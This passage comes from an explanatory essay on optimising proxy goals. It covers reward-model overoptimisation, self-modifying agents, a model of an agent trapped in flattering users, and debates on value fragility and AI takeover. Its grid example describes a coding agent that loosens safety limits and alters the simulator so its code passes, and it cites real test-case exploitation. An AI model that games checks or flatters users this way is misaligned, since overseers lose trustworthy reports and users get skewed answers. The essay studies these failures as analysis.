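The bracketed term grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the chosen outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If c is 0.5, m is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits and the whole bound is about 2.3 million.

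That is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, so whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. The paper suggests terabytes for each outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives. But terabytes seems to be the length of a complete description of one outcome, whereas the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are and would reach terabytes only if they were almost unimaginably rare.

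The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. The paper acknowledges this and proves a version in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same score. It argues that groups needn't help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same circumstances. That argument seems less convincing for broad groups. If a designer could describe one wide class of safe outcomes that the agent could almost always reach, p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would nearly vanish.

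The paper's example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy goal counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The paper cites 2026 work on coding agents that exploited test cases in a similar way. Designers can rule out any one trick after they notice it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

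Another theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, shows why a weak agent can still be useful. However little information the designer provides, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation makes the agent do better than an uninformed one, as long as the policies that look equally good beforehand aren't all equally good in fact. On the farm, the right degree is a harvest of 4. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding the right degree, and finding it by experiment requires some way to measure U.

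### When a small error stays small

Errors in V need not be disastrous under strong optimisation. If V is within e of U for every option, the agent loses at most 2e, however hard it searches. The option that looks best to the agent, d_V, has a true score of at least V(d_V) − e. V(d_V) is at least V(d_U), which is at least U(d_U) − e. The true score of d_V is therefore at least U(d_U) − 2e.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends this to agents that can rewrite themselves. The agents earn between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of γ the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose V is wrong by up to e per step, loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, that is 2 out of 100. Random errors of the same size can reduce the total by 0.5 on average, so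 the worst case is not an extreme outlier.

The ability to self-modify doesn't increase this loss, because the agent, like the paperclip machine, rejects any change that would make it worse at pursuing its current V. Tětek and colleagues find the same for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world and for one that discounts the future slightly too much.

An agent with the right goal that optimises imperfectly has no such protection. Suppose its choices are always within 1 point of the best possible total of 100, as judged when it starts. It might adopt a change that ruins its behaviour 460 steps later. By then each reward counts for less than 1% of its original weight, so losing all later rewards lowers the total by less than 1 point. But someone who still cares about the agent's performance at step 460 loses everything. In general, the loss after t steps can reach e/γ^(t−1), where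 e is now the error in optimisation, until nothing is left to lose. This is a worst case for an agent that can change itself however it likes, not a claim that typical agents would deteriorate this fast.

The guarantee for false goals requires V to be nearly right everywhere. The farm robot's V fails this condition because it leaves out the soil, and the gap between V and U keeps growing as the soil gets worse. The student's V meets the condition. Her error is about 2 points when she first gets stuck, so she can lose at most about 4 points per step, and she actually loses 1.97. That loss is small on a scale from −1 to 100, but the best she could achieve was 0.97, so it takes her to the bottom of the scale.

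### Reward models as proxies

Developers of language models usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here U is what people want and V is the reward model's score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising such a V in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the large one, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores for the language models' answers kept rising, while the large model's scores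 rose at first and later fell.

One optimisation method was to draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If d measures how far this moves the answers from the original ones (the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the gain in true score closely followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The experiment reproduced the pattern from the farm example in real language models, although the "true" score came from another model, not people.

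Razin and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the most accurate reward model isn't necessarily the best one for training a language model. Accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly. A language model learns from differences in score between its own answers, so if those scores are nearly equal, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

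Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time and a fair one half the time, and almost never writes nonsense.

| | Good | Fair | Nonsense | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 |
| Less accurate reward model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The signal is the rate at which the expected score rises as the language model shifts towards good answers. It equals 0.5 × 0.5 times the gap between the scores for good and fair answers. The language model at first learns 100 times as fast from the less accurate reward model, because that reward model is wrong only about answers that are very rare. A false V is adaptive here if training time is short. In an example this simple, multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would work equally well, so the problem is the learner's limited sensitivity,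 as it was for Rayo and Becker's gatherer.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow, and that a less accurate one can then produce more improvement in the same time. They also show that the best reward model for training one language model may work poorly for another, because the two write different answers. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. This is consistent with Gao's result. A reward model that is wrong about rare answers works well until the language model starts writing them, and strong optimisation makes the language model write whatever scores highest. In the table, nonsense scores 0.5, which is still lower than good answers score. If it scored 1.5, the language model would first improve and then gradually learn to write nonsense.

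Building a goal into training can also destroy information that a later goal would need. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a program that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Its designer can train it to estimate probabilities and let each user decide what risk to accept, or can make some errors count more during training. If the designer weights errors this way and also uses the usual methods for keeping models simple, the program may learn to give nearly the same score to two groups whose true risks differ. A user with different priorities cannot then separate them. Gans proves that under certain conditions, learning the probabilities first is at least as good for every user. However, a program with the goal built in may serve users better if they find the probabilities hard to use.

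### A model of preferences that sustains itself

In all of these cases, someone could discover the error by looking at the results. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose mistaken model of other people's preferences keeps producing evidence that supports the model. The agent wants users' approval and can either flatter them or be honest. Users approve of flattery with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. But the agent models both probabilities with a single number, θ. It assumes that users approve of flattery with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent the possibility that they like both.

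If the agent flatters a fraction f of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = f p_S + (1 − f)(1 − p_H).

Suppose an agent assumes that users approve of flattery with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it flatters if θ is above 0.5 and is honest if θ is below 0.5. Suppose users actually approve of flattery 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An agent that always flatters learns that θ is 0.6, infers that users would approve of honesty only 40% of the time, and goes on flattering. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. The flatterer would get more approval by being honest, but it never tries honesty, so it doesn't find this out. It would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time to learn to prefer honesty.

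| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | either habit sustains itself |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | neither habit lasts |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | flatters |

In the third row, each habit does worse than the agent expected and makes the other look better, so the agent keeps switching between them. Honesty is the only possible long-run behaviour if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If the agent had an accurate model of users, p_H would only need to be higher than p_S for it to settle on honesty.

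The first two rows differ only in that approval is 0.2 higher for both kinds of answer. Adding the same constant to every option doesn't affect an agent with an accurate model, but it creates a trap for this agent. So a designer could make things worse by rewarding honesty more and flattery a little more too.

The trap depends on the agent being unable to learn that users like both kinds of answer. An agent with a separate number for each kind would escape after trying honesty often enough. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched the regions the theory predicts, and conclude that designers should work on what agents can believe as well as what they are rewarded for. But a match in behaviour is only indirect evidence that a language model reasons with a single number, since other causes might produce similar regions.

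### Do values have to withstand a search?

Much of the worry about proxies concerns future AI systems far more capable than people. In the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving one component of human values out of an agent's goal could spoil almost everything. A powerful agent that had all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. This is an informal version of the omitted-attribute theorem, in which variety is the omitted attribute, as soil was in the earlier example.

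Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the view of agency behind such arguments. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), he contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child cares about working hard. The other cares about how highly his mother would rate his plans, so he has a reason to look for plans that fool her, and her judgement has to withstand that search. The first child's values influence which plans he thinks of and which he rejects. He isn't looking for flaws in her judgement or in anything else, because a plan to deceive her doesn't appeal to him.

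On this view, an agent can have imperfect values without seeking out the cases where they are most wrong. A farmer who cares about her harvest doesn't usually compare every possible use of her land. She considers a few familiar crops for next spring and picks one. If her V neglects the soil, she may damage it somewhat, but she won't necessarily end up at −90.

The reply seems right about people, and it shows that the theorems don't automatically apply to everything that has values. It is less clear whether the reply covers very capable agents. An agent that compares more plans and takes the one it values most comes closer to the search the theorems assume, even if it never thinks about its own values. Gao's experiment suggests how comparing more plans could cause harm, since harm appeared when the number of answers drawn became large. But the score was the explicit target in that experiment,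 so it doesn't test an agent of Turner's kind. Turner would also say that the agent's values affect which plans it generates, whereas the experiment drew answers without regard to the reward model.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that value is fragile, which he takes to mean that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He thinks extreme optimisation makes the worry notably stronger, and asks whether we could build very capable systems and still avoid a future shaped by such optimisation. He also considers whether sharing power among many agents with different values would help. People often assume it would, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this.

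Carlsmith also separates fragility from the question of whether an AI system would try to seize power. Fragility most directly concerns how good the future would be if a system with slightly wrong values controlled it. If taking over were very easy, a system with exactly the right values might still have reason to do so, in order to bring about what it valued. If taking over were difficult and risky, fragility could also matter to the system's decision, because it would gain more from takeover if its own values ranked a future it controlled far above one that people controlled.

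In another essay, *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he points out that the argument also applies to people. No two people have exactly the same values, even after reflection. If every small difference became disastrous under enough optimisation, each of us would have reason to fear a future shaped by almost anyone else. Someone could accept that conclusion or take it as a sign that some differences in values are harmless.

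The two sides can agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a capable agent would choose roughly as if it had compared all its available options by V, including those where V is most wrong. If it would, V has to be nearly right for every option the agent can reach, and a more capable agent can reach more of them. If the agent's values also limit which options it considers, V needs to be nearly right only for those, since errors elsewhere may never affect a choice.
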